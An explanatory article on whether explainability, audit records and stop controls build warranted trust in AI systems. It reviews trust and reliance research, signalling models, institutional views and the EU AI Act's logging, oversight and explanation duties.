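# Explainability, traceability and interruptibility as sources of trust in AI systems

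## What trust in an AI system is, and the three design properties

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to depend on it when a mistake could harm them. Many designers, standards bodies and lawmakers hold that trust must come from the system's design, and they emphasize three properties above all: the system can give reasons for its outputs (explainability), it leaves a record that someone can audit (traceability), and a person can stop it (interruptibility). In their view, advertising, labels and a friendly tone are no substitute for these properties. Others think that trust comes mainly from the system's performance, the institutions behind it, or branding and communication.

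Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, argued for building trust through design at the United Nations' AI for Good summit in July 2026. People used to judge a caller by the voice, an institution by its documents and a seller by the reviews. According to Mondaq, Vogels argued that AI now lets anyone forge all of these cheaply, and proposed "verifiable trust" in their place. In the Spider's Web interview *"AI nie zna prawdy". Współtwórca potęgi Amazona ostrzega* (2026), he illustrates the contrast with examples from Amsterdam's history. The public scales in the market let buyers check the goods, while a bank's marble front suggested that the bank would still be there next year but did not make its arithmetic more accurate.

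Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business AWS, wrote in November 2026 that "trust isn't built by making promises about our intentions". What builds it, in the post that Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* quotes, is engineering that keeps outcomes under control whatever model runs inside. Garman does not value all the controls equally: a kill switch is like a car's emergency brake, which nobody relies on as the main protection. Vogels and Garman also have something to sell. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) that an AWS product can give an AI agent its own identity, restrict what it can reach and record what it does. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by acting on other software or the world.)

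Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, although TechTarget's guest post *How CIOs should architect trust in AI* calls it a "system property". Engineers can build in an explanation or a log, but people may or may not trust the system as a result. A claim that such a feature builds trust therefore needs two tests, one of whether it makes people trust the system more and one of whether it makes their trust more accurate. A persuasive explanation of a bad recommendation could increase trust without making it more accurate.

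### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most research on trust in AI starts from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust in automation as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Later authors often define trust as a "willingness to accept vulnerability" instead, but both definitions involve risk. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) argues that trust does not arise where the person sees no possible loss. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for holiday ideas out of idle curiosity is not trusting it.

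They add that trust is always trust *to do something*, and they call that something a contract. A person may trust a system to find the cheapest fare but not to keep a passport number private. Saying that people "trust AI" is therefore not very informative unless the contract is specified.

Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a system, and of those who run it, that justify depending on it. People can fail to trust a system that has these qualities, or trust one that lacks them. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good models and good interfaces, so polish and accuracy often occur together, but the polish does not cause the accuracy. If someone quietly made the model worse, the user would still trust it as much as before.

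This thought experiment leads to a definition of warranted trust as trust caused by the system's actual trustworthiness. Researchers can test for it by measuring how much people trust the system, changing how trustworthy it is, and measuring their trust again. The amount by which trust changes shows how much of it was warranted. Unwarranted trust can still turn out well by luck, as when a user trusts an excellent model because they love its interface and never feels betrayed.

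Reliance is the observable act of following a system or delegating to it, whatever the person feels. People can therefore rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. Similarly, an employee whose firm books all travel through an AI system relies on it every week but may think it works very badly. Trust without reliance also occurs, when someone who generally trusts an adviser decides that a particular piece of advice is wrong.

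Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues describe a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer unaided but misses it after incorrect advice from an AI system. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right, and appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. If a system errs at random, so that nobody could spot the bad cases, and is better than the person on average, the person does best by always following it. Each error they follow still counts as overreliance, even though the policy was sensible. A person can tell good advice from bad only when the errors have a pattern they can learn to recognise, or when something in the case reveals the error.

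### What an explanation, a record, a stop control and a brand offer

A user might give an AI agent a payment card and ask it to book a return flight from Lisbon to Oslo and two nights in a hotel, for less than €900 in total, with free cancellation. The agent searches several sites, compares offers, fills in the passenger's details and pays. The article in Spider's Web points out that an agent with access to someone's mail, calendar and card is a different class of product from a program that only writes text, because its error can be a completed payment or a confirmed order.

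An AI system is explainable if it gives people reasons for its outputs that they can understand. For example, the agent might propose a flight at six in the morning because the later one would land after the hotel's reception closes. A user who knows that the hotel has a night desk can check this reason against that knowledge and reject the proposal before paying. How useful the explanation is depends on its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes what actually produced the output. If the agent dropped the later flight because the airline's page failed to load, and generated the remark about reception afterwards, the user would be checking a reason that played no part in the proposal. Even a faithful explanation may be of little use. According to Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation supports warranted trust only if the person understands the system's true reasoning and it matches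 their idea of good reasoning on the matter. A traveller who does not know how fare classes work could not judge reasoning that depends on them.

A system is traceable if it leaves a record from which people can reconstruct and audit its decisions and actions. Here the record might hold the time of each search, the offers that came back, the user's instruction about free cancellation, and the payment. It is mostly useful afterwards, such as when the hotel charges a cancellation fee and the user needs to find out whether the agent ignored the instruction or the hotel mislabelled the room, and then claim the money back from the right party. The record's reliability depends largely on who keeps it and whether they could alter it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) recommends tamper-resistant cryptographic records, along with proofs that let outsiders confirm what an agent did without having to trust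 the platform.

Interruptibility means that people can pause or halt the system during operation and leave it in a safe state. Leaving it in a safe state is the harder part. If a user halts an agent that is booking a trip after it has paid for the flight but before it has reserved the hotel, the user has a flight to Oslo but no room. A better control would show what the agent had already bought, release any provisional bookings and let the user finish by hand. Because a payment takes only a second or two, a stop button is also much more useful if the agent pauses for approval before it pays. When the control works, it limits the user's loss. Interruptibility is different from perceived control, which is a person's feeling of being able to steer or stop the system. A button that closes the chat window while the booking continues on a remote server gives the user that feeling without stopping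 the agent.

None of these properties makes the agent better at finding flights. They help only if someone reads the explanation, consults the record or presses the stop button in time, and whether people do so is an empirical question.

Reassurance is the attempt to win trust through brand, labels, statements or tone, without changing the system. The travel company might put a familiar logo on the agent, add a badge reading "responsible AI", publish its principles, or give the agent a warm and confident manner. Some of these signals can be informative. A user who sees a well-known name may reason that a large firm has a reputation to lose and will refund a botched booking. If the firm does refund botched bookings, the logo is evidence about the people who run the system, and the system's trustworthiness depends partly on them. If the firm has no refund policy, the user has only the reassurance,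 and can't tell the difference at least until the agent makes a mistake.

### Whose trust is at issue

So far the user has been the one who trusts the system, but often somebody else bears the consequences. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring system. The loan officer who uses it risks lending to someone who will default, while the applicant risks being refused or charged a higher interest rate than they deserve. An explanation that satisfies the officer may do nothing for the applicant, who might never see it.

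People affected by a system may have no choice about it. Vogels's example in Spider's Web is an algorithm that the city of Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for fraud checks. The city had removed the direct data on migration but left in a score for how well each person spoke Dutch, which correlated strongly with migrant status. The recipients had not decided to depend on the algorithm and could not withdraw from it, so "willingness to depend" describes their position badly. Traceability is more valuable to them than a stop button in a caseworker's office, because it can help them learn that the system singled them out and contest the selection. The travel agent also affects people other than its user, such as the companion whose passport number it sends to a hotel.

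The organisation that deploys a system has different concerns, because it is responsible for thousands of decisions it will never review individually. In InfoCom's *Shawn Bice, VP of AI Services AWS* (2026), Bice gives the example of an airline whose agent handles hundreds of thousands of rebookings. Even a small failure rate can leave thousands of passengers in difficulty and damage the airline's reputation. Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, says in Observer that companies deploying agents on AWS keep asking who decides what an agent can do and how they can see what it has done. These questions concern permissions and records, and Schmidt does not mention whether an agent can explain its reasons in fluent English.

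A regulator deciding whether to accept a company's assurances should ideally rely less on personal trust than anyone else does. It wants evidence that it could check without the company's cooperation, or that an independent auditor has checked. The Forrester analyst in Observer similarly argues that when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent's software and the security controls, customers need an independent way to test whether the controls work.

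Most of the public have never used the system, so they can hardly base their opinion of it on its explanations or logs. They rely on news reports, the experiences of friends, and their general view of the companies and authorities involved. A survey of the public and an experiment with users can therefore produce opposite results about "trust in AI" and both be correct.

### How researchers measure trust and reliance

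The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants worked with an AI adviser and then rated four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI." Questionnaires are easy to run and suit the definition of trust as an attitude, but they measure trust only if the situation involves some risk. Jacovi and colleagues object that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

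Researchers can instead watch what people do, counting how often participants end up agreeing with the system or change an answer after seeing its advice. These counts measure reliance but not whether it was appropriate, since a person who agrees with the system nine times in ten may have excellent judgement or none. Schemmer and colleagues argue that even counting how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice is not quite enough, because in many cases the person already had the same answer and the advice changed nothing.

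Their remedy is to have people answer first, show them the advice, and let them answer again. Only the cases where person and system disagree, and one of them is right, go into the measure. It consists of two ratios:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the answers that were wrong at first and on which the AI system was right, the share that the person corrected.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the answers that were right at first and on which the AI system was wrong, the share that the person kept.

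In an invented example, a user of the travel agent decides which of two itineraries meets the requirements for each of 100 trips. The user first chooses alone, then sees the agent's recommendation, then makes a final choice. The fourth column below gives the results when the agent only states its recommendation, and the fifth when it adds persuasive reasons.

| User's first choice | Agent's advice | Decisions | Right at the end, advice only | Right at the end, with reasons |
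|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 27 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 74 | 77 |

With advice only, relative AI reliance is 18/30, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 16/20, or 80%. The user and agent together are right 74 times, while the user alone would have been right 60 times and the agent alone 70. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases like this, where the pair does better than either would separately. With persuasive reasons, relative AI reliance rises to 90% and relative self-reliance falls to 50%. The pair is right slightly more often, 77 times, but the agent has now talked the user out of ten right answers instead of four. Overall accuracy doesn't show this increase. Whether the result is an improvement depends on how much harm the errors do and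 who is harmed.

A similar pattern appears in real data. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised the first ratio compared with explanations that pointed to influential features, and lowered the second compared with no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, ranging from about 1% to about 25% for the fall in the second ratio.

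People's answers to trust questionnaires can also differ from their behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues had about 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system that was right on half of the reviews shown. One group also saw an explanation showing which words had influenced the advice. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% in that group and 29.6% in the other, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while relative self-reliance hardly differed. Average stated trust was almost the same, at 4.40 with explanations and 4.45 without. Individual trust scores had a standard deviation (their typical spread around the average) of about 1.17. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and about 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The effect size for stated trust was only about 0.04. A correlation,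 written r, measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between what people said about relying on an AI system and how often they took its advice. Their questionnaire answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, which is not negligible but leaves most of it to other causes.

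Reported trust and actual reliance probably differ for several reasons. People usually rate their trust once, at the end, as an overall impression, but they decide whether to rely on the system case by case. People who doubt the system may still rely on it because they doubt themselves more, are short of time, or have no other source of advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. Someone who likes a system because it tends to agree with them can also report high trust without having tested it on a hard case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that had measured appropriate reliance and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal it.

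The behavioural measures also have limits. Twenty of those 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers, seven used a simulated AI system, and most of the tasks had a fixed right answer that a person could accept or reject. The travel agent's task is different. A user who hands over a card and goes to lunch has made no initial choice to keep or correct, and there may be several good ways to get to Oslo. With agents, researchers have to look at other behaviour, such as how large a budget the user delegates, whether they open the record afterwards, and when they press stop.

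## Arguments for and against design as the basis of trust

Supporters of basing trust on design disagree about how a log or an explanation would lead to trust. Such a feature might inform people about the system, give them good grounds for trusting it, or be something that only the maker of a sound system can risk offering. Opponents mostly accept that these features are worth having, but doubt that they create trust.

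In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) classified 172 papers that discuss trust according to the ethical principles they cover. Transparency and explainability came up in 108, accountability in 23, and contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision) in only eight. Many of the papers on explainability simply assumed that it builds trust.

### Information about performance, process and purpose

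Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* that trust guides when operators rely on a complex machine, because they cannot watch it all the time or understand it completely. Operators base this trust on what they know of the machine's performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). They rarely see the workings directly, so they get most of this knowledge from a display. Lee and See conclude that designers can match trust to the machine's capabilities by choosing what the display shows.

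Trusting an automated system more or less than its abilities warrant can do damage. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

A user could learn about the travel agent's performance from a record of its past bookings, and about its process from an explanation. Neither would necessarily reveal its purpose, such as whether its maker earns a commission from one airline. A stop button may help trust grow even though it provides no information about the agent, because people mostly learn what an automated system can do by using it, and trying one is less risky if they can stop it.

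Lee and See cite findings that count against the view that a good track record makes other information about a system unnecessary. A small fault with unpredictable effects lowered operators' trust more than a large but constant one, and people went on relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault in advance. Trust seems to depend on how a machine fails as well as how often. A track record also helps little with a new system or in new conditions.

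A bigger problem for Lee and See is that displays influence trust in ways that have nothing to do with the machine. In research they review, a formal photograph of the author made an article seem more trustworthy, and pilots followed an aid's advice more blindly when it included detailed pictures. They answer that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They would even consider a simpler, less capable machine if people understood it well enough to use it better.

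If Lee and See are right, people who can observe a system's process should adjust their trust faster when its capability changes. The advantage should be largest with unfamiliar systems and in new conditions. If showing people the process generally raised their trust in good and bad systems alike, the argument would fail.

### Trust as the expectation that a contract will hold

Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust in a system is warranted only when it is caused by the system's real ability to keep its contract. People cannot perceive that ability directly, so their trust needs grounds that reflect it. These grounds can be intrinsic, when people understand the system's reasoning and find it sound, or extrinsic, when they go by its behaviour. A patient may similarly trust a doctor who cites respectable studies, or one with a long history of correct diagnoses. Explanations can supply intrinsic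 grounds, and records extrinsic ones. People who have neither are more likely to trust a system for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Jacovi and colleagues describe a classifier that is right only half the time but errs in a pattern that an explanation could reveal. Suppose that a credit model makes yes-or-no recommendations and judges 45 of 50 salaried applicants correctly, but only 5 of 50 self-employed ones. A loan officer who learns this can follow the model for salaried applicants and do the opposite for self-employed ones, and will be right 90 times out of 100. The model is no more accurate than before, but the officer now knows when it is likely to be wrong.

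*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) objects that contractual trust need not be appropriate, since a person's beliefs about a system may have no relation to its trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues can accept this, because their causal condition for warranted trust is meant to exclude such cases. They have more difficulty showing that explanations are necessary. Laypeople often cannot judge a system's reasoning, and a long history of correct bookings could warrant trust in an agent whose reasoning nobody understands, which favors the view that trust comes from performance.

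But somebody has to collect the history and check that it resembles the cases the user will face. Jacovi and colleagues list expert opinion, data from actual use, and test sets as sources of such evidence. They describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation. Each source is only as reliable as the method behind it. For laypeople, then, their account supports traceability more strongly than explainability.

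Researchers could check this with the test for warranted trust. When the system secretly gets worse, trust should fall most among people who see an honest record of results or an explanation they can judge, and hardly at all among laypeople who get only a technical explanation.

### Explanations as grounds for trust

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, reject the general claim that explanations are a suitable means of increasing trust. An explanation cannot raise trust that is already at its maximum, it may reveal a fault, and people may not understand it. They still want systems to be explainable, but for the sake of trustworthiness. By their definition, a system is trustworthy to a person in a given context if

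- it works properly in that context, and
- the person would be justified in believing that it does, if they came to believe it.

A new system for detecting cancer can be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist friend who does not know how it works. An accurate explanation can give the oncologist the justification they lack for trusting the system, even if it does not change how much they trust it.

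Kästner and colleagues argue that designers should put trustworthiness before trust because they have more control over it, whereas trust also depends on advertising, friends and preconceptions. They also give a moral reason, which is that a racist system for assessing defendants is likely to do wrong whether or not the judge trusts it. Finally, they expect trustworthiness to help in the long run, because people who have learned to trust a bad system may stop when it fails, while a system that works well gains trust through good experiences.

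This argument depends heavily on defining trustworthiness to include justification. Under that definition, anything that justifies belief in a system makes it more trustworthy, and a long record of success could do that as well as an explanation. Kästner and colleagues also use an internalist notion of justification, which roughly means that a belief is justified by the reasons available to the person who holds it. A plausible but false explanation might then be enough, provided that the system happens to work. They could answer that they recommend only accurate explanations, but the people who receive an explanation often can't tell whether it is accurate.

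They regard the link between explanations and justification as a theoretical point, which experiments cannot settle. But researchers could test their claim about the long run by following users for months, though an hour-long experiment would miss the effect. Users might at first trust a sound system with accurate explanations no more than a faulty one with good advertising, but they should come to trust it more as the faulty system's failures accumulate.

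### Costly features and cheap slogans

A feature can also be informative because of who is willing to offer it. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, developed this idea for employers who cannot see how productive an applicant is. In the standard model, summarised in *Signaling to Experts*, education teaches nothing useful but is harder for less productive workers to obtain. Employers can then learn something from a degree because a less productive worker would not have found it worth getting.

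Suppose that there are two makers of AI agents, a sound one whose agent works as promised and an unsound one whose agent does not. Opening the agent's records to the public costs the sound maker 2, mostly for storage and staff. It costs the unsound maker 10, because the records expose failures and lead to refunds, repairs and fines. Either maker gains 6 if users trust it and nothing if they do not. A slogan such as "AI you can rely on" costs each of them 1. If users trust any maker that offers the feature in question, the makers' profits are:

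| Feature | Sound maker | Unsound maker | Who offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open records | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 10 = −4 | Only the sound maker |
| Slogan | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 1 = 5 | Both |

Users who trust only makers with open records will therefore be right, even if they never read the records. They learn nothing from the slogan, since both makers use it. Once users realise this, they should stop responding to the slogan, and the 1 spent on it will be wasted.

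The records are enough to tell the makers apart as long as the gain from being trusted lies between their two costs, here between 2 and 10. If the gain rose to 12, the unsound maker would still come out 2 ahead after opening its records. The consequences of exposure therefore have to be more severe where trust is very lucrative.

All this fails if users cannot tell real records from fake ones. If a convincing forgery costs only 1, the unsound maker will forge its records and make 5. The sound maker is tempted to do the same, since it makes only 4 with honest records. Both then display records, and users learn no more from them than from the slogan. If users then ignore all records, a maker that paid for honest ones loses 2. Vogels makes a similar complaint about cheap forgeries.

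Users don't have to detect the forgeries themselves. Suppose that an auditor catches a share *q* of them, and that a maker caught forging loses the gain of 6 and pays a fine of 4. The average profit from forging is then

6(1 − *q*) − 4*q* − 1 = 5 − 10*q*.

The sound maker prefers honest records once the auditor catches more than one forgery in ten, while the unsound maker keeps forging until the auditor catches more than half. Customers also differ in how well they can judge an agent directly. A bank's security team may be able to assess an agent's logs, but a traveller probably cannot. *Signaling to Experts* extends Spence's model to employers who differ in how expertly they can judge workers directly, which seems closer to the market for AI agents.

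Signalling can cost more than it is worth. Autor uses Spence's model in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* to show that a market can produce too much information. If a bad booking agent did little harm, it might be wasteful for every sound maker to spend 2 to distinguish itself from the others. But unlike education in Spence's model, records also help makers find and correct faults.

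If the model is right, companies that open their records voluntarily should have fewer failures than those that do not, while companies with slogans should have about as many failures as companies without them. Users should also respond more strongly to records that they know are difficult to forge.

### Trusting, checking and relying

Many people would say that trusting someone means depending on them without checking. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) discusses a definition of this kind that Ferrario and colleagues proposed for medical AI. Under this definition, a physician at first relies on the system while gathering information about how well it performs, and begins to trust it once they rely on it without gathering more.

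If this is right, a user who reads an agent's log is not trusting the agent, and neither is one who stays ready to stop it. Duenser and Douglas report Karoline Reinhardt's argument that transparency is more useful for managing a lack of trust than for creating trust. People who ask for transparency are asking for more control, which reduces the risk they perceive and so their need to trust. Controls might even make a system seem less trustworthy, because people may attribute its good behaviour to the controls. Similarly, parents who track a teenager's phone learn little about whether the teenager would come home on time without the tracking.

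However, even with a record of the rebooking agent's work, the airline cannot check every case, so it still depends on the agent for nearly all of them. Checking can also lead to trust, as it does for the physician in Ferrario's account, who stops monitoring the system only after a period of checking it. And a person can be willing to depend on a system while still checking it occasionally. The objection still has some force, because trust requires something to be at stake. If a perfect stop button removed every possible loss, users would not need to trust the agent.

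The argument for design as the basis of trust applies less to explanations than to records. Duenser and Douglas point out that a user who accepts an explanation must still trust the developer to have made it accurate, whereas seeing how the system actually operates reduces the need for that trust.

Researchers could test whether controls build trust or merely replace it by giving people an agent with a log and a stop button for several weeks, then removing both. If the controls built trust, people should open the log less often over those weeks and keep delegating about as much after the removal. They should delegate much less once the controls are gone if the controls had only replaced trust.

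Some philosophers object to all talk of trust in machines because they think only someone with goodwill or moral obligations can be trustworthy, and AI systems have neither. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Others think good performance and justified beliefs about it are enough, but they have trouble explaining how trusting an AI system would then differ from relying on a laptop battery. Zanotti and colleagues propose treating trust in AI and trust between people as separate but related notions, and tying trustworthy AI to the ethical values involved in a system's design and use. According to Mitja Kara's essay on trust in AI, Simion and Kelp hold that a system is trustworthy if it reliably fulfils its function within ethically acceptable limits, which would allow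 a self-driving car to be trustworthy without having goodwill.

Most of the evidence is compatible with both positions, since a sceptic can replace "trust" with "willingness to rely" and still ask whether explanations and records increase it. The sceptics have a stronger case about blame. Duenser and Douglas warn that treating AI systems as moral agents obscures the responsibility of their developers. For example, a traveller stranded by a bad booking has a complaint against the company rather than the software.

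### Rules and enforcement

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that most people are subject to AI rather than users of it. They often do not know that an AI system contributed to a decision about them, could not assess the system if they did, and can rarely refuse. They therefore cannot form trust in individual systems. People already cope with other complicated parts of society by trusting that rules exist and that somebody enforces them. Lee and See similarly note that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession, without knowing how able a particular engineer is.

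Knowles and Richards conclude that members of the public will trust AI when they can see that rules exist, that independent experts have the power to enforce them, and that harmful systems get withdrawn. They do not mean trust in the companies, whose certification of their own products would not be enough. They even propose that explaining a system's inner workings to the public would erode trust by suggesting that ordinary people need to understand AI to be safe from it.

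The philosopher Onora O'Neill holds that trust is good when it matches how trustworthy the trusted party is. Hardly anyone could judge this for every system they encounter, and on the institutional view auditors and regulators do it for them. Kara, who cites O'Neill, also thinks that trust in AI depends on who developed a system, who profits from it and which regulations apply. An explanation of a single output would not provide any of this information.

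Knowles and Richards agree that regulators still need something to inspect. They say a system should have no part in a decision if nobody can explain to the relevant experts how the system reaches that decision, and they see documentation open to outside auditors as central to enforcement. Explainability and traceability therefore remain important in their argument, but it changes who the explanations and records are for. A defender of design could object that people like the welfare recipients in Rotterdam would want to know why the algorithm selected them. Knowles and Richards want the public to be able to challenge AI systems, including in court, but they think documents about who judged a system good enough, and on what grounds, would serve the public better than a simplified account of how it works.

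Knowles and Richards's claim that public explanations erode trust is a conjecture, but an experiment could test it. Researchers could explain to one group how a welfare algorithm works, tell a second group that an independent auditor examines such algorithms and has shut several down, and tell a third group neither. Knowles and Richards would expect the explanation to lower trust and the news about the auditor to raise it, compared with the third group. But the shutdowns might alarm people more than they reassured them, which would count against the institutional argument.

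### Cues

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, question whether design can be separated from communication. People cannot see trustworthiness, so they infer it from cues. A cue is anything in a system that affects their trust, from an accuracy figure to the look of the page. People with the ability and motivation may examine a cue carefully, while others use rules of thumb, such as assuming that a system that can explain itself must be capable. For the second group, the mere presence of an explanation may increase trust, much as a badge would.

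Liao and Sundar illustrate this with an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses to patients and sends these to their doctors to verify. The app lists the symptoms that most influenced each diagnosis. Liao and Sundar expect the list to help doctors, who can compare it with what they know of the disease, but think it could make patients trust the app too much. For patients, they have higher hopes for the doctors' ratings of earlier diagnoses and a certificate from the company's internal review board. These are estimates based on earlier research. The certificate is a questionable choice, since Knowles and Richards would hardly accept a company's own board as a sufficient basis for public trust.

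Even if features influence trust only through cues, not all cues depend on the system's quality. If a diagnostic app becomes less accurate, an honest record of its diagnoses will show more errors, while its logo and friendly tone stay the same. Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the maker uses it truthfully, it reflects the system's actual qualities, and it leads the intended users to judge those qualities accurately. A feature may meet the last requirement for doctors but not for patients, so designers cannot establish that it is a good basis for trust by examining the system alone.

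To guard against deception, they recommend "expensive" cues, such as audit trails, thorough documentation and certification by established review boards. They count a cue as expensive if a maker must invest in it to present it believably. In Spence's model, a cue distinguishes sound makers from unsound ones only if it costs the unsound maker more or benefits it less. If an attractive chart of the reasons for each diagnosis costs both makers 4 and still leaves each with a profit of 2, both will offer one.

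An expensive brand can sometimes meet this condition. Suppose an advertising campaign costs 8. Trust is worth 12 to the sound maker, whose customers come back, but only 6 to the unsound one, whose customers leave after the first failure. The sound maker would gain 4 from the campaign and the unsound one would lose 2, so users would learn more from the advertising than from the chart.

Researchers could test how much an explanation's content matters by building an accurate and a faulty version of the diagnosis app, and giving each either a real explanation or an empty one that only restates the diagnosis. If Liao and Sundar are right, patients should trust both versions more with any explanation, even an empty one, while doctors who see the faulty version's real explanation should trust that version less. If real explanations also led patients to distrust the faulty version, explainability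 would be a better basis for public trust than the argument from cues suggests.

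## What design frameworks, standards and laws require

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI, which they published in April 2019. The guidelines have four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which the group called crucial for building and maintaining users' trust. Explicability means that a system's makers are open about its purpose and abilities and can explain its decisions, as far as possible, to the people affected. Where nobody can explain why a model produced a particular output, the group accepts other measures, such as a record that outsiders can audit. In its checklist for developers, the group also asks whether there is a stop button or some other way to abort an operation safely.

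The group stated the link between explicability and trust as a principle and did not test it. It also did not say clearly whose trust it meant. AlgorithmWatch's *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* asks whether the AI, the people behind it, or both are supposed to be trustworthy. It also asks whether the same recommendations suit the engineers who maintain a system and the people who use it.

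The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles a month later. According to *Exploring the landscape of trustworthy artificial intelligence*, its 37 members and five other countries endorsed them. Under the principles, AI systems should be transparent enough that people affected by an output can understand and challenge it. When the OECD revised the principles in May 2024, it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. It also moved traceability from the principle on safety to the one on accountability. The principles are not legally binding and do not specify what engineers should build.

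### The duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, made much of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Other systems count as high-risk because they are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. In Jacovi and colleagues' example of credit scoring, the software company would be the provider and the bank the deployer, while the loan applicant would be neither.

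Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records should help people notice when the system may have become dangerous or has changed substantially, and should allow the provider and the deployer to monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a police database, the records must at least show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for other systems, and the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

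Article 26, in the Commission's text, requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 19, reproduced in DATUREX's *Automatically generated logs*, places the same duty on providers. None of these articles lets the loan applicant see the logs. A public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can request documentation kept under the Act if its work requires it. Since the amendments of July 2026, these requests go through the market surveillance authority, the national office that enforces the Act.

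**Information for deployers.** Article 13 requires that a high-risk system be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures, and how to collect and read its logs. A bank could learn from these instructions that a credit model does badly with self-employed applicants, if the developer had tested for this. The instructions must also describe any technical features that explain the system's outputs, which is a weaker duty than having to build them.

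**Oversight and stopping.** Article 14, in the Commission's text, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies,
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias,
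- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse what it produces, and
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last item is close to the definition of interruptibility used here, including the safe state. Only the item on automation bias directly concerns overreliance, and it requires only awareness. An overseer trained to recognise automation bias may still approve a wrong recommendation when busy. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself rather than only require that people can be aware of it. They also doubt that the Act's focus on providers is enough, since overreliance depends partly on how the deployer organises the work. The Act does regulate behaviour for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on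 a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, though lawmakers can waive this for police and border control.

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act also includes a general duty on AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to use AI systems sensibly, but lawmakers weakened this duty in 2026. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

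**Explanations for the people affected.** Article 86, in the Commission's text, lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank that refused a loan could probably comply by saying that a model produced a score, that a loan officer reviewed it, and that irregular income weighed most heavily. It would not have to reveal how the model computed the score.

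The Commission had left this right out of its original proposal. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the Commission was confident that testing and risk management before release would protect people well enough. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, but the commentary concludes that it can still be useful alongside data protection law.

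### Which duties apply in December 2026

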